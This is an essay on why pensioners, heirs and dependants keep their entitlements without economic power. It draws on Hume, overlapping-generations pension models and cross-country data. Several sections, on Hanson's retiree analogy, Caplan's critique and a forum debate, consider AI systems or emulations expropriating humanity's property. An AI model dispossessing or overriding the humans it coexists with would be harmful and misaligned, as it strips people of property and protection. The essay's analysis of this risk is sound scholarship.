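# Why people without economic power have often kept their pensions, inheritances and legal protections, and whether humans could do the same under AI

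## The argument from retirees, heirs and dependants

Economically inactive groups live mainly on income, property or care that does not depend on their current work. They include retirees, heirs, children and many disabled people. These people sell little that others need to buy, and most of them could not defend a house or a savings account by force. Yet in many societies they have kept their pensions, inheritances and legal protections for generations. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect machines to take over all paid work, which would put everyone in roughly the position of a retiree. They ask whether the arrangements that protect pensioners today would then protect everyone.

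Retirees keep their property even though workers outnumber them in most countries, are physically stronger, and produce the goods that retirees consume. A law that gave the wealth of everyone over 70 to everyone under 70 would immediately enrich the majority, but the young do not pass one. This would be odd if rights rested on usefulness or force.

In *Of Justice*, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume imagined a rational species living among humans but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment. Hume thought people should treat such creatures gently out of humanity, but would owe them nothing as a matter of justice. He wrote that "our permission is the only tenure" by which they could hold their belongings. Hume thought animals were plainly in this position. He said Europeans had imagined that Native Americans were too, and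 had thrown off every restraint in dealing with them. Many nations barred women from owning property, though Hume believed women could usually break up the alliance of men against them by charm and persuasion. He therefore allowed that personal ties to the strong could protect people who had neither strength nor economic output.

Hume's account also covers heirs. He argued that property should pass to children and relatives because this encourages the people who earn it. An heir can therefore be idle and still hold a secure title, since the title exists to motivate the parent. This explanation works only as long as somebody wants the parent's effort.

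Later philosophers faced the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* describes contractarianism as the view that moral norms get their force from an agreement among self-interested people. To be included, a person must be able to add to what the others produce together, or at least disrupt it. Eva Kittay and Martha Nussbaum object that this excludes severely disabled people from justice altogether. Lawrence Becker replies that healthy people would want insurance against becoming disabled, and so would agree to a decent standard of care for anyone who needs it. But a healthy person who knows their own condition has little reason to pay the same premium as someone already ill. Andrew Cohen argues that those who can't bargain can gain standing through a third party. When Bob will deal with Jane only if she respects his dog, the dog gains standing. Julia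 Tanner points out that the dog's standing then depends on what Bob happens to care about.

These theories are about what would justify rights and do not explain how any actual pensioner got a pension. They do suggest looking in the historical record for workers who expected to need the same protection later, and for powerful people who insisted on protection for somebody else.

### Choosing a country to retire in

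In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson used retirement in an argument about robots. He had asked a class of law and economics students what kind of future robots they would like, and most wanted weak, short-lived ones with low status and no values of their own. Two dozen experts at a workshop were more willing to accept powerful robots, but mostly agreed it was very important that the robots have the right values. Hanson thought both groups were worrying about the wrong thing.

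Someone who had to leave their country and pick another would want to live near people they know and like, in a place where others value their skills, goods are cheap, and their life and belongings are safe. They would not look for a nation of sickly and stupid people or consult an international survey of values. Someone choosing a place to retire would care less about the market for their skills but would otherwise want the same things.

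Hanson argued that while robots are not vastly more capable than people, humans should want them as productive partners who accept a common law for settling disputes. Once they are, humans will have few skills to sell and will resemble the retiree abroad. The most important thing then is that robots are law-abiding enough to respect human property. If they are, Hanson expected humanity's "retirement income" to buy a comfortable, if not central, place in a very rich world.

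The argument works only if robots use the same law to keep the peace among themselves as they use with humans, a condition Hanson mentions only briefly. Foreign retirees usually benefit from a shared law of this kind. The local courts protect them, but exist because the locals need them, and would be there anyway. If the law were not shared, someone would have to maintain a separate system for the retirees' benefit, and it is hard to see who would have a reason to do so.

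Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* explains why a little property might be enough to live on. Interest rates have long been high and typical wages are far above subsistence, so modest savings today could keep many descendants alive if property rights stay secure. Richer neighbours might still outbid those descendants for scarce things such as houses with a sea view.

Hanson gave reasons for expecting that security in *The Age of Em*, which describes a future economy run by "ems", software emulations of human brains. Bryan Caplan, another economist, quotes the passage in a critical review for Econlib (2016). Hanson writes that people today do not kill retirees and take their things, partly because doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political systems on which everyone relies, and partly because people have many direct social ties to retirees. Hanson concedes that humans expect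 to retire, whereas ems do not expect to become human, but replies that retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways. Ems might therefore leave humans and their property alone if they shared institutions with humans and kept up social ties with them.

Caplan's objection concerns time. Ems would run so fast that they would live through millennia in a single human year. If each em generation had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, Caplan calculates, the chance per human year would be around 40%. The figure fits about a hundred em generations a year:

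1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

If the risk were fifty times lower, at 0.01% per generation, the cumulative risk would be about 1% over a year and roughly 63% over a century. This calculation assumes that the risk is constant and independent across generations, which may be too pessimistic, since a rule that has already lasted a hundred generations could be safer than a new one. Even so, Caplan has found a real gap in the comparison, because a retiree needs the law to hold for twenty or thirty years, while humanity would need it to hold indefinitely.

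### The exchange over pensioners

The same comparison came up later in an internet forum debate about whether AIs would leave human property alone. One commenter argued that humans exclude animals from the system of property rights because animals cannot resist, and because humans want the animals' land and have little use for their labour. The commenter concluded that humans will be in the same position once an AI economy can run without human workers.

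A second commenter replied that the same is true of pensioners, disabled people and rich people who live off capital gains, and asked why the property system does not dispossess everyone who will never work again.

A third commenter answered that people expect to become old and feeble, and do not want to lose their rights when they do. People who cannot work also often have relatives who can, and who care about them. Even the Nazi government met resistance from families when it began killing disabled people. The commenter added that the law has shut whole groups out of ownership, including enslaved people, children, and wives under coverture, the common-law doctrine that gave a husband control of most of his wife's property. The second commenter accepted this history but drew a different conclusion, that what matters is whether a given being is inside or outside the system of property rights.

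That is true, but it leaves open why pensioners are inside the system. The third commenter's reasons, that everyone ages and most people have families, are facts about human lives. Another participant said that the young leave the old alone because they hope to retire, love their parents, and would find it hard to organise against the accumulated power of the old. Only the last reason might apply to AIs, and this participant doubted that it would delay clever AIs for long. Someone replied that any group that organises against another in this way invites others to do the same to it. Guive Assadi develops this fear into a full argument about AIs in *The case for AI property rights*.

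Slavery also undermines the idea that economic value brings rights. According to Simard (2023), enslaved people made up about 30% of the population of the American slave states by the time of secession. Their market value was between 15% and 20% of all the wealth in the United States, nearly 50% more than the country's manufacturing and railroads combined. That value went to their owners, who therefore had a strong reason to keep the law as it was.

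Under slavery, legal status decided who could own property. The law review article *Manumission for Chimps* (2018) cites *Tannis v. Doe*, an 1852 Alabama case which held that the law could deny slaves the right to own property, but that this bar did not apply to slaves whose owners had freed them. Freed slaves could therefore own property even though their skills had not changed. Being economically useful was not enough to secure rights in Alabama, and the case of pensioners suggests that people can also have rights without being useful in this way.

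### The argument in steps

The argument from retirees, heirs and dependants is about entitlements, which are claims to income, property or protection that law or settled custom recognises.

1. Economically inactive groups produce little that others must buy, and many of their members could not defend their holdings by force.
2. In many societies their entitlements have lasted anyway.
3. Something other than current usefulness or force must therefore have protected them.
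4. Whatever protected them would also protect humans living among AI systems that outperform them at every paid task. (This is the premise in dispute.)
5. Humans could therefore keep their entitlements without economic power.

The "whatever" in the disputed premise could refer to several kinds of protection, and some would carry over to humans under AI better than others. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes protections that may hold among any group of agents from those that rely on empathy or conformism, which AIs may not share to the same degree. An example of the first kind is that anyone who tries to recruit a majority to plunder a minority risks punishment if word gets out before the majority has formed. Humans are probably safe if protections of this kind matter most, but not necessarily if empathy or conformism matters more.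 Finding out which matters more requires evidence about what protected particular people in particular places.

### What people can lose, and how

Retirees, heirs and dependants rely on three different kinds of claim. Property is a claim to keep what one already has, such as a house, shares or an inheritance. Promised income is a claim to continued payments from someone else, such as a state pension or a disability benefit. Protection of the person is a claim not to be killed, confined or abandoned.

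People can lose promised income, property or legal protection without losing the other two. A wife under coverture could lose control of her property while the law against murder still protected her. The creatures Hume imagined would be treated gently but own nothing. A pensioner whose payments stop may keep their house, and the state may kill a patient who has money in the bank. Promised income is in one respect the easiest to take away, because a government can end a pension just by not paying it, but has to send someone to seize a house.

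People can lose wealth through expropriation, which means taking property or cancelling a claim without adequate compensation, or through erosion, in which inflation, taxes or rule changes reduce a claim's real value while its legal title stands. If prices rise at 7% a year, a pension fixed in money terms loses about half its purchasing power in ten years, even though no one has broken a promise or passed a hostile law. Anyone who counts only expropriations would record that pension as a success. The distinction could be decisive for humans in an AI economy, because they may keep legal title to their shares and still be able to buy very little with them.

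### Problems with the evidence

Claims that survive are easier to notice than claims that do not. A pension scheme that still pays has members who can describe it, while one that stopped paying eighty years ago may have left only a few boxes in an archive. Similarly, if ten of a hundred family fortunes from 1900 remain, a researcher who interviews today's heirs will meet only the ten families who kept their money and may conclude that fortunes last.

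An exchange in the forum debate illustrates this survivorship problem. One participant argued that capitalism and property rights had lasted 5,000 years, while the population grew by about five orders of magnitude. Another answered that the people who did well under that system had destroyed or dispossessed many weaker populations. Both statements can be true, because property can survive as an institution even when particular owners lose theirs. The same problem arose when two participants argued over the English enclosures, which turned common land into private holdings. One said that the elite had impoverished the peasants to enrich itself. The other said that enclosure had probably helped to raise food production, and that living standards eventually rose for every class. Enclosure strengthened private property but took a customary entitlement from the villagers who had lived off the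 commons, and the later gains went largely to other people.

Another problem with the argument is that some inactive groups, especially rich heirs, were never weak. An heir may do no work and still employ lawyers, lend to governments and dine with ministers. Caplan makes a version of this point against Hanson, who describes the humans in *The Age of Em* as marginal. If subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets and housing, Caplan writes, nobody would call them marginalised, because they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". A long-lived fortune may therefore be evidence of what wealth can buy, but it is weak evidence of how a society treats people without power. Retirees in a democracy also have some power, though less than rich heirs, because they can vote.

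Even when a group really is weak, several explanations may fit its survival equally well. In *Retiring Humans*, Hanson describes a talk he gave to about 70 retired people, many of whom believed that only empathy keeps others from killing retirees and taking their property. Hanson thought they were missing the economic reasons. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* points out that the good treatment of the elderly cannot settle this disagreement, because most people would not want to rob the elderly even if the law allowed it. Better tests are groups that the majority would happily rob, such as criminals, some foreigners, hated minorities and the dead. The post's view that such people usually fare much better than they would without law is a guess, made without looking into it closely.

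A list of pensioners and heirs who kept their money is good evidence only if it also shows, for each case, who could have taken the money, what stopped them, and what happened in places without that obstacle. The last part is the most useful and the one people most often leave out. If the affection of working children keeps old people in their homes, old people without children should lose their homes more often. If votes protect pensions, pensions should be less safe under governments that hold no elections.

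## Supporting the old because one expects to be old

Workers who expect to be old have a reason to want pensions to exist later, but they have a reason to pay for other people's pensions today only if paying now makes it more likely that they will collect later. A worker of 30 who votes to abolish pensions will want one in about forty years, but the people who would have to pay for it are small children now or have not been born, and they will decide for themselves whether to pay. So the fact that the young will be old themselves, which is usually the first explanation given for why they do not rob the old, explains little on its own. Economists have studied what could make collecting later depend on paying now, mostly with the overlapping-generations model, in which each generation is young while the previous one is old.

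### A trade that no market can arrange

The American economist Paul Samuelson set out the model in 1958, and Lee (2019) explains it in *Samuelson's Contributions to Population Theory and Overlapping Generations in Economics*. Samuelson imagined an economy without houses, machines, storable food or anything else that lasts. People work for two periods and are retired for a third, so retirees can eat only what others are producing at the time. Samuelson counted children's consumption as part of their parents' and otherwise left children out.

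Workers in this economy could try to save by lending. Older workers need a borrower who will still be earning when they retire. Only younger workers qualify, and they earn just as much and have their own retirement to think about. The older workers therefore have to lend on very poor terms. With a constant population and one standard assumption about how people value consumption, the interest rate is about minus 70% per period, so a lender gets back about 30 cents on the dollar. In the model, people who earn 1 in each working period consume about 1.43 when young, 0.43 in later working life and 0.13 in retirement. An even split would give them 0.67 in every period.

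Samuelson's remedy was a "Hobbes-Rousseau social contract", in which workers support today's retirees through contributions or taxes, and the next generation of workers supports them in turn. This is a pay-as-you-go pension. If the population grows, retirees earn a kind of interest on what they paid in. When each generation is 20% larger than the last and every worker pays in 25, every retiree gets 30.

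A shrinking population has the opposite effect. *Conflict Crisis and the Future of Old Age Security* describes a common argument that a contract between generations is unstable because workers can easily be generous to a small retired generation but may find supporting a very large one an intolerable burden.

Samuelson had shown that the contract would make people better off, but not that they would keep it. A young generation would do best by paying nothing now and still collecting later.

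### When paying is worthwhile

Suppose a young person earns 100, is asked to pay 25 to support the old, and will have no income in old age except a pension. The value of consumption to this person is its square root, so an extra unit matters more when they have little. The next generation will support them only if they have paid. Let p be the chance of both reaching old age and collecting the pension.

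Paying: √75 + p√25 ≈ 8.66 + 5p

Refusing: √100 = 10

Paying is better if 5p is more than 1.34, so p must be at least about 0.27. A worker who sees only a one-in-three chance of receiving the pension therefore still gains by paying. The threshold is low because 25 is worth much more to an old person with nothing than to a young person with 100.

Someone with p = 0 never pays, because 8.66 is less than 10, and making the contribution smaller does not change this. The same would be true of a person who knew they would die young, a person who never aged, or an AI system that did not expect newer ones to supersede it.

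The threshold rises quickly for people who will have other money. If a worker is certain to reach old age and will have a private income of 25 by then, the pension raises their consumption from 25 to 50. This is worth 2.07 to them instead of 5, so they need to be about 65% sure of collecting. A worker who will have a private income of 100 should refuse even if the pension is certain, because it adds only 1.18 to the value of their old age and they give up 1.34 now. This kind of self-interest can explain why people of modest means support pensions, but it gives the rich little reason to.

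The example also depends heavily on the assumption that the next generation supports only those who paid. If it supported everyone, refusing would be worth 10 + 5p, which is more than paying would be worth for any value of p.

### Who punishes a generation that refuses

Hammond (1975), in *Charity*, modeled the problem as a game in which each player in an endless line decides once whether to support the player before them. Support can last forever if each player gives it only when everyone earlier in the line has done so. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy because a single refusal makes everyone afterwards refuse too.

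A milder rule, under which players simply copy the person before them, does not work. Offerman, Potters and Verbon (1998), in *Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment*, explain why, using a version of the game in which players get 50 each if everyone pays and 30 each if nobody does. If one player refuses to pay, the next is supposed to refuse as a punishment. But because that player's own successor will copy them, they get 30 if they refuse and 50 if they pay. They do better by forgiving the refusal, so the threat of punishment is not credible.

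*Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods* (Rangel, 2003) describes a credible rule that is less drastic than endless refusal. Only the generation that refused to support the old loses its pension. The workers who withhold that pension are following the rule, so the next generation supports them as usual.

For this to work, each generation has to know enough about the past to tell workers who withheld a pension as punishment from workers who withheld it out of greed. Venkataraman Bhaskar's *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model* (1998) shows that if people can see back only a fixed number of generations, no support survives when everyone follows a definite rule. Support can survive if people partly randomise their choices, but this fails once their preferences vary slightly at random.

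A family can easily meet the information condition. Commenting on Buchanan's *Social Security Survival* (1983), a paper about the American state pension, the economist Mancur Olson retold a French folk tale in which a peasant gives in to his wife's complaints and decides to turn out his old father. He sends his son to the barn for the best horse blanket to keep the old man warm. The boy brings back half a blanket and explains that he is saving the other half for his father, and the grandfather is allowed to stay. The boy has seen how his father treated his grandfather and will one day run the house, but very few workers know how their grandparents' generation treated the pensioners of its day.

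Later work extended the argument to groups whose members work side by side at different ages. Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, showed that people with limited careers will cooperate more if the organisation goes on indefinitely. Members in their last period have no future benefits to lose, so nothing can induce them to make an effort. The others can accept this and still work, because they would lose many later years of benefits if they shirked. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved more generally that almost any mutually beneficial arrangement can last if lives are long enough and overlap for long enough. On this account the old can keep their place without being useful, because everyone joined expecting the oldest members to stop contributing.

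All these results depend on the chain having no known end. Suppose everyone knows that generation ten will be the last. Nobody will be there to support it in old age, so it has p = 0 and keeps its 100. Generation nine can work this out and also refuses, as does every generation back to the first, so the chain never starts. The same would happen if everyone knew that generation ten would live on but never grow old.

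An uncertain end weakens support for the pension much less than a certain one. In the example above, a worker with an 80% chance of reaching old age should keep paying as long as the pension has at least about a one-in-three chance of lasting until then.

### A law that each generation sells to the next

A young generation could also refuse to support today's old and found a new pension scheme that begins with itself. It would keep its 100 now and still hope to collect 25 later. The trigger strategy rules this out by assuming that later generations would never trust the founders. In *Laws as Assets*, Kotlikoff, Persson and Svensson (1986) looked for a reason the young would not do this that did not depend on permanent distrust.

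The main example is a tax on savings. Once a generation is old, its savings already exist, so taxing them is a painless way to fund its public services. But young people who see the tax coming will not save. Everyone would gain from a ban on the tax, but each generation governs itself and can lift its own ban when it gets old.

Kotlikoff and colleagues proposed a law that exempts the old from heavy taxes on savings and requires the young to contribute a fixed sum toward services for the old. In effect, the young buy the law from the old. They pay because it will protect their own savings and because they can sell it to the next young generation when they are old. If the old break the law, the young will write a new one instead of buying the existing one, and the old will immediately lose the money from the sale.

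In the paper's numerical example, the law survives at any price between 0.015 and 0.02. The old would gain 0.015, or about half a percent of national income, by breaking the law, so they must receive at least that much for keeping it. Writing a new law costs 0.04, measured by its value in old age. Money doubles in value between youth and old age in this example, so that cost is equivalent to 0.02 in youth, and the young will write their own law if the price of the existing one is higher. If the law survives, people go on saving, and national income is 2.9, compared with 1.9 without the law.

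In this account, the old are protected because starting again takes resources. Kotlikoff and colleagues think it can take a lot, since people have sometimes fought wars to settle their institutions. They also describe a version in which writing a new law takes no resources, but it works only if breaking one law ends all such laws, which brings back the permanent distrust.

The same reasoning could apply to pay-as-you-go pensions, with payroll contributions as the purchase price. Nobody needs a certificate, because a shared understanding is enough. Its inventors admit that this makes the theory hard to test, since almost any payment from young to old could count as buying the law. The theory also fails for parents who care about their children's welfare as much as their own, because they would not mind losing a sale price that would stay with their children.

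### Insurance that any generation can refuse

These models assume that every generation faces the same conditions, but slumps, wars and epidemics hit some age groups harder than others. Lancia, Russo and Worrall (2024), in *Intergenerational Insurance*, asked how generations should share such risks when each can refuse. In their model, the old never give to the young because they won't live to benefit. The young give to the old only if they expect to be at least as well off as they would be without the arrangement.

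Suppose the old have suffered a disaster and need more than the young are willing to give. A planner can ask the young for less, which leaves the old worse off, or promise the young more in their own old age, which leaves the next generation with a larger bill and a stronger temptation to refuse. The best plan does some of both, so one generation's bad luck raises the bill for the next generation and perhaps for several more. Once promises have fallen low enough that the young no longer want to refuse, the planner can set new promises that don't depend on the original disaster.

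This is less insurance than people would choose if they could sign contracts before birth. Laurence Ball and Gregory Mankiw found that such hypothetical contracts would spread each shock evenly over all later generations. Lancia and colleagues point out that some later generation would almost certainly refuse to comply. They also note that living standards of the young have fallen relative to those of the old in many rich countries, which could make future workers less willing to pay.

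An earlier version of the paper, Lancia, Russo and Worrall's *Optimal Sustainable Intergenerational Insurance* (2020), applies the model to state pensions. If a government could make every generation pay, the best scheme would combine a flat-rate pension with a means test. If it needs their consent, part of the pension has to depend on what the pensioner paid in. In practice, pensions follow past earnings closely in Germany and France, and less closely in Britain and the United States. A scheme that relies on contributors' consent therefore disadvantages people who were never able to contribute.

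### Disability, and why childhood is different

Because workers can also become disabled, they have a self-interested reason to support people who already are. This is Lawrence Becker's insurance argument, which a variant of the pension example can illustrate. Suppose workers earn 100 while healthy and nothing if disabled, and each has a 10% chance of becoming disabled. If the healthy pay 5 each, the disabled can receive 45 each. This raises the value a worker can expect to get from consumption from 9.0 to about 9.44, so every worker can expect to gain by joining.

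This insurance is in one way easier to keep going than a pension. Contributors and claimants are alive at the same time, and a worker who pays in January may need to claim in March, so the promise does not depend entirely on people who have not been born. But a worker who knows that their own chance of disability is below about 4% would do better to stay out, and if enough such workers leave, those who remain have to pay more.

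An adult born without an inborn disability cannot acquire it later, so their p is zero and they would never pay to insure themselves against it. They might want cover in case they have a disabled child, but then they are acting for someone else. Only a contract signed before birth, like the ones Ball and Mankiw imagined, would make inborn disability a risk that everyone shares. People born disabled may still benefit from arrangements that others made for themselves, since a ramp built for injured workers also helps someone who has never walked. Cash benefits that depend on past contributions do not reach people whose disability has kept them from contributing.

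The theory explains support for children just as badly, even though everyone has been a child. Adults who refuse to support children cannot lose the care they themselves received as children. Rangel shows that selfish generations will spend nothing on later generations if that spending is the only thing they have to decide.

Pensions can change this, because workers may pay for schools if they believe that the next generation will honour their pensions only if they do. That incentive can disappear if the law guarantees pensions regardless of what the old did for the young. Rangel finds that compulsory pensions can reduce what selfish generations spend on their successors. Even when the incentive remains, it protects children only as future taxpayers, so it gives workers no reason to support a child who will never be able to work.

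Yet children receive a great deal. Lee uses data from many countries to compare the average ages at which people earn and consume income. In most poor and middle-income countries, and in two hunter-gatherer groups, resources flow on balance from old to young. They flow towards the old in only about half a dozen rich countries. This partly reflects the large number of children in poorer countries, but it means that most of these societies transfer more to children, whose support self-interest explains worst. Something other than self-interest must be protecting children, and it may protect the old as well.

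### Whether workers reason this way

Offerman and colleagues tested Hammond's game on 77 people at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. Players sat in a line, and after each choice there was a 10% chance that the line would end, so nobody knew who would be last. A player who paid received 50 guilders if the next player also paid, and 15 if not. A player who refused received 70 if the next player paid, and 30 if not. In theory the players could all have paid and received 50 each.

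Only 5 of the 31 choices, or 16%, were to pay. The experimenters also asked for written strategies, and 72% of the players planned to refuse whatever anyone else did. Only two of the 39 thought of anything like a trigger strategy. In a second version, the experimenters gave players an earlier participant's advice, which explained the trigger strategy and why it would benefit everyone. The share of choices to pay rose to 37%, but 42% of the players still planned to refuse regardless. When Offerman and colleagues simulated long lines using these strategies, payment started at 37% and soon fell to 7%, because players who always refused led later players with trigger strategies to refuse too.

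This is a small experiment with strangers, and real workers cannot decline to pay their taxes. But it suggests that people do not establish a contract between generations on their own, even when they would benefit from it. Offerman and colleagues also doubt that experience would help much, because nobody can be young again after learning how their own children treat them. If so, self-interest is more likely to keep an existing pension scheme going than to create one.

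The economist James Buchanan tried to explain why the state pension had such wide support in the United States. By his account, politicians of all parties in 1983 treated it as untouchable, and even young workers supported it, though they could apparently have earned more by investing privately. Buchanan argued that private investment was the wrong comparison, because abolishing the pension would not release young workers from paying for the old. The scheme already owed about $8 trillion in promised benefits, against an official national debt of just over $1 trillion, and no government was likely to default on all of those benefits. Voters over about 40 would want their money, the poorest pensioners would need welfare, and many workers would have to help their own parents.

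Suppose these costs would use up 60 cents of every dollar that a young worker saved in pension taxes. Buchanan calculates that the worker should then support the existing pension as long as its benefits are worth more than 40 cents for each dollar of tax. In the earlier example, the same adjustment means that refusing to pay 25 saves a worker only 10, because the other 15 goes to replacement taxes and support for needy parents. The threshold for p then falls from 0.27 to about 0.11.

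This helps explain how young people who tell pollsters they doubt they will ever get a state pension can still have a selfish reason to support the system. A worker who thinks the odds are five to one against getting a pension is above the lower threshold, and a worker who expects a reduced one may be too. Wanting to keep paying would count against self-interest as the explanation only among people who are sure they will get nothing and have no parents to support. Even then, the conclusion would depend on what they thought they would lose if the system were abolished.

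Buchanan's evidence was mostly the behaviour of politicians, which also has other possible explanations, such as the number of pensioners who vote. His argument implies that support for a pension can look solid for decades while the reasons for it weaken. Higher payroll taxes or a later retirement age make the bargain worse for young workers, but each worker has a reason to turn against the pension only when the expected benefits fall below the critical level. Buchanan warned that if many workers reach that level at about the same time, a system that had seemed politically sacred could lose its support very quickly.

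## What voting power explains and what it does not

Retirees can vote, and in many countries they turn out more reliably than the young. But they are a minority of the electorate, so they would lose if every worker voted to cut pensions. Economists who explain pensions by voting therefore have to identify who else supports them, and most point to either the middle-aged or the poor.

### Who votes with the old

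The American economist Edgar Browning proposed the middle-aged in 1975. Suppose an electorate has equal numbers of young, middle-aged and old people, and each stage of life lasts twenty years. They vote on a permanent scheme in which every young and middle-aged person pays 10 and every old person receives 20. The old gain 20 and pay nothing. The middle-aged have one payment to make before they collect. The young have to pay twice, so they would break even if there were no interest, and they lose once interest is counted. At 2% a year, the scheme is worth this much today:

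Old: 20

Middle-aged: −10 + 20/1.49 ≈ 3.5

Young: −10 − 10/1.49 + 20/2.21 ≈ −7.7

Two thirds of the electorate vote in favour. The median voter, whose preference is in the middle of the range and who decides the result under simple majority rule, is middle-aged. A vote counts the same however much the voter stands to gain or lose, so at 3% interest the scheme would still pass even though the middle-aged would gain only about 1 and the young would lose more than 9.

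Once the scheme is running, the middle-aged have already paid 10 in their youth. They cannot get that money back by voting against the pension, so they ignore it and compare the 10 they owe now with the 20 they will get in twenty years. That is a return of about 3.5% a year, even though the scheme pays no interest over a whole lifetime. If they could earn 4% elsewhere, they would vote against the pension and it would be defeated. Galasso and Profeta (2002), in *The political economy of social security*, describe a calculation of this return for the median American voter, aged 44, at several presidential elections. Social Security, the American state pension, almost always paid better than the alternatives.

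More recent estimates show how much difference the payments already made make to the result. *The Political Economy of Social Security Reform* (Boskin, Perez and Bennett, 2019) estimates that 40% of American voters will pay more into Social Security over their lives than they get out, but fewer than 10% will if only future payments and benefits count. These figures assume that the government keeps paying benefits under current rules, which it cannot afford to do indefinitely.

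In Browning's model, voters make one permanent choice. If they could vote again, somebody could propose suspending the pension for one period and restarting it in the next. The middle-aged would save 10 now and still collect 20 later, and the young would also save 10, so together they would outvote the old by two to one. Majority rule lets a pension survive without the consent of the young, but something like the trigger strategies or costly new laws in the earlier models must still deter the middle-aged from suspending it.

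*A Positive Theory of Social Security* (Tabellini 1990) drops the assumption of a single permanent vote, because legislatures change pension laws repeatedly. In its model, people vote again in every period and do not expect the result to affect later pensions. Workers pay in proportion to their wages, but all retirees receive the same amount. Parents and children care about each other a little.

Suppose three workers earn 50, 90 and 160, and each has one retired parent. A 10% tax raises 30, enough to pay each parent 10. Each person values a parent's or child's money at 60% of their own. The poorest worker pays 5 and values the parent's pension at 6, so this worker votes in favour. The other two workers pay 9 and 16, so they vote against. All three parents vote in favour. Even the richest worker's parent gains, because the pension is worth 10 to the parent and the child's tax of 16 counts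 as a loss of only 9.6. The pension passes by four votes to two.

The poorest worker would not give a parent 5 directly, because the gift would be worth only 3 to the giver. The pension is a better deal because richer workers pay for half of it. If all three workers earned 100, they would all vote against the pension and the result would be a tie. Tabellini therefore expected pensions to be larger in countries with more unequal incomes and in countries with more old people. Figures for 1978–82 fitted both predictions.

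### Pensions under governments that hold no elections

If either coalition is the main reason pensions exist, countries without real elections should have smaller ones. Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin (2002), in *Social Security and Democracy*, tested this on 90 countries, using averages for 1960 to 1990. They took public pension spending as a share of national income (GDP) mostly from the International Labour Organization. The democracy index they used runs from 0, for countries such as Iran and Tanzania, to 1, for countries such as Japan and the United States.

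Full democracies spent 3.7 percentage points of GDP more on pensions than complete autocracies, a very large gap given that the average country spent only 2.2% of GDP. But democracies were also richer and had older populations. Among countries with similar incomes per head, the gap was 0.9 points. Among countries that also had similar shares of people over 65, democracies spent about 0.9 points *less*. The margin of error around that last figure runs from almost zero to about 1.7 points less. This is too uncertain to conclude that democracy reduces pension spending, but it is fairly strong evidence that democracy does not increase it by much.

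The share of old people in the population mattered much more. For each extra percentage point of the population over 65, countries spent roughly 0.6 percentage points of GDP more on pensions. This link was about the same in democracies and nondemocracies, although Mulligan and colleagues expected voting theories to imply a stronger link in democracies, where a larger old population has more votes.

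The evidence fit Tabellini's idea of a coalition of the old and the poor particularly badly. In the 65 countries with usable figures on inequality, more unequal countries did not spend more on pensions, whether or not they were democratic. Such a coalition should also want high earners to pay the pension tax on their whole salary, but Mulligan and colleagues found that democracies were, if anything, more likely to cap the tax, exempting earnings above a certain level. They also note that the link with inequality was statistically significant in only five of twelve versions of Tabellini's own analysis.

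A comparison across countries can mislead if democracies differ from autocracies in ways nobody measured. Countries that changed their form of government are useful because much else about them stayed the same. Spain and Portugal were dictatorships until the mid-1970s, while Italy was a democracy throughout. From the mid-1960s to the late 1980s, pension spending rose by 6.2 percentage points of GDP in Spain, 4.9 in Portugal and 6.2 in Italy. In Spain and Portugal, it grew about as fast before the dictatorships fell as afterwards.

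Greece fits the voting theories better. Its pension spending hardly grew under the military government of 1967–74 but later rose rapidly, for a total increase of 6.5 points. However, the rapid growth began only around 1980, several years after elections returned.

Brazil spent much more on pensions in the 1980s than Peru did, although Peru was more democratic for most of the decade and had a population of similar age. Brazil was also richer, which may explain some of the difference. In Chile, General Augusto Pinochet's regime took power in 1973 and by 1975 had added almost 40 percentage points to the payroll tax on employers. Income per head fell by 22% in the same period, and Mulligan and colleagues suggest that the regime may have raised the tax to keep up social spending as the economy shrank. By 1981 Chile was spending between 6% and 10% of GDP on social security and welfare, depending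 on the source, though only 6% of Chileans were over 65.

These findings have several weaknesses. Democracy, income and age are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate. Comparing countries with the same income and age structure could also hide part of democracy's effect, if elections help to make countries richer or people live longer. Many of the pension figures for poorer countries before 1975 are missing. The figures also leave out military pensions, though this probably makes autocracies look less generous than they were. Dictators may also pay pensions because they fear that their subjects would otherwise demand the vote, in which case elections would protect pensioners even in countries that do not hold them. Mulligan and colleagues found little sign that governments copy their neighbours once they had allowed for income and age.

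*Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2003), a follow-up covering 142 countries, again found slightly lower pension spending in democracies, but this time the difference was small enough to be due to chance. It did find clear differences in how governments treated opponents. Democracies were less likely to use the death penalty or censor the press, and spent about 3.4 percentage points of GDP less on their armed forces. Police torture also seemed to be less widespread. Mulligan and colleagues argue that dictators use these methods to keep rivals out of office, whereas cutting pensions would do nothing to keep them in power. Under a dictatorship, people with no economic power might therefore be less likely to lose their pensions than to be physically harmed, particularly if they criticised the government.

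### Whom the pensions cover

Brown and Hunter (1999), in *Democracy and Social Spending in Latin America, 1980–92*, compared 17 countries and found that democracies spent more on social programmes as a whole than authoritarian governments did, especially in poor countries during economic crises. When Avelino, Brown and Hunter (2005) separated the types of spending, they found that the effect of democracy came from education.

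Huber, Mustillo and Stephens challenge this more directly in *Politics and Social Spending in Latin America*, which covers 18 countries from 1970 to 2000. They argued that we should not expect one year of democracy to change a pension system, so they measured each country's accumulated experience of democracy. On this measure, democracy raised spending on social security and welfare in the long run. Their argument is a reasonable objection to studies of yearly changes, but it applies less well to Mulligan and colleagues, who averaged over three decades. The findings may differ partly because of the region studied. Latin American countries had unusually old and large welfare systems for their level of income, and parties and unions there may have needed decades of open politics to extend them.

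Huber and colleagues also found that highly repressive regimes cut health and education but not social security. This is less surprising given the history they describe, in which Latin American governments first gave pensions to soldiers, police, judges and civil servants, then to groups such as bank employees, miners and railway workers, and only later to employees in general. In many countries, between 20% and 60% of the workforce was still outside the system at the end of the century. A regime that was harsh towards the poor could therefore still have good reasons to keep paying the people the system covered.

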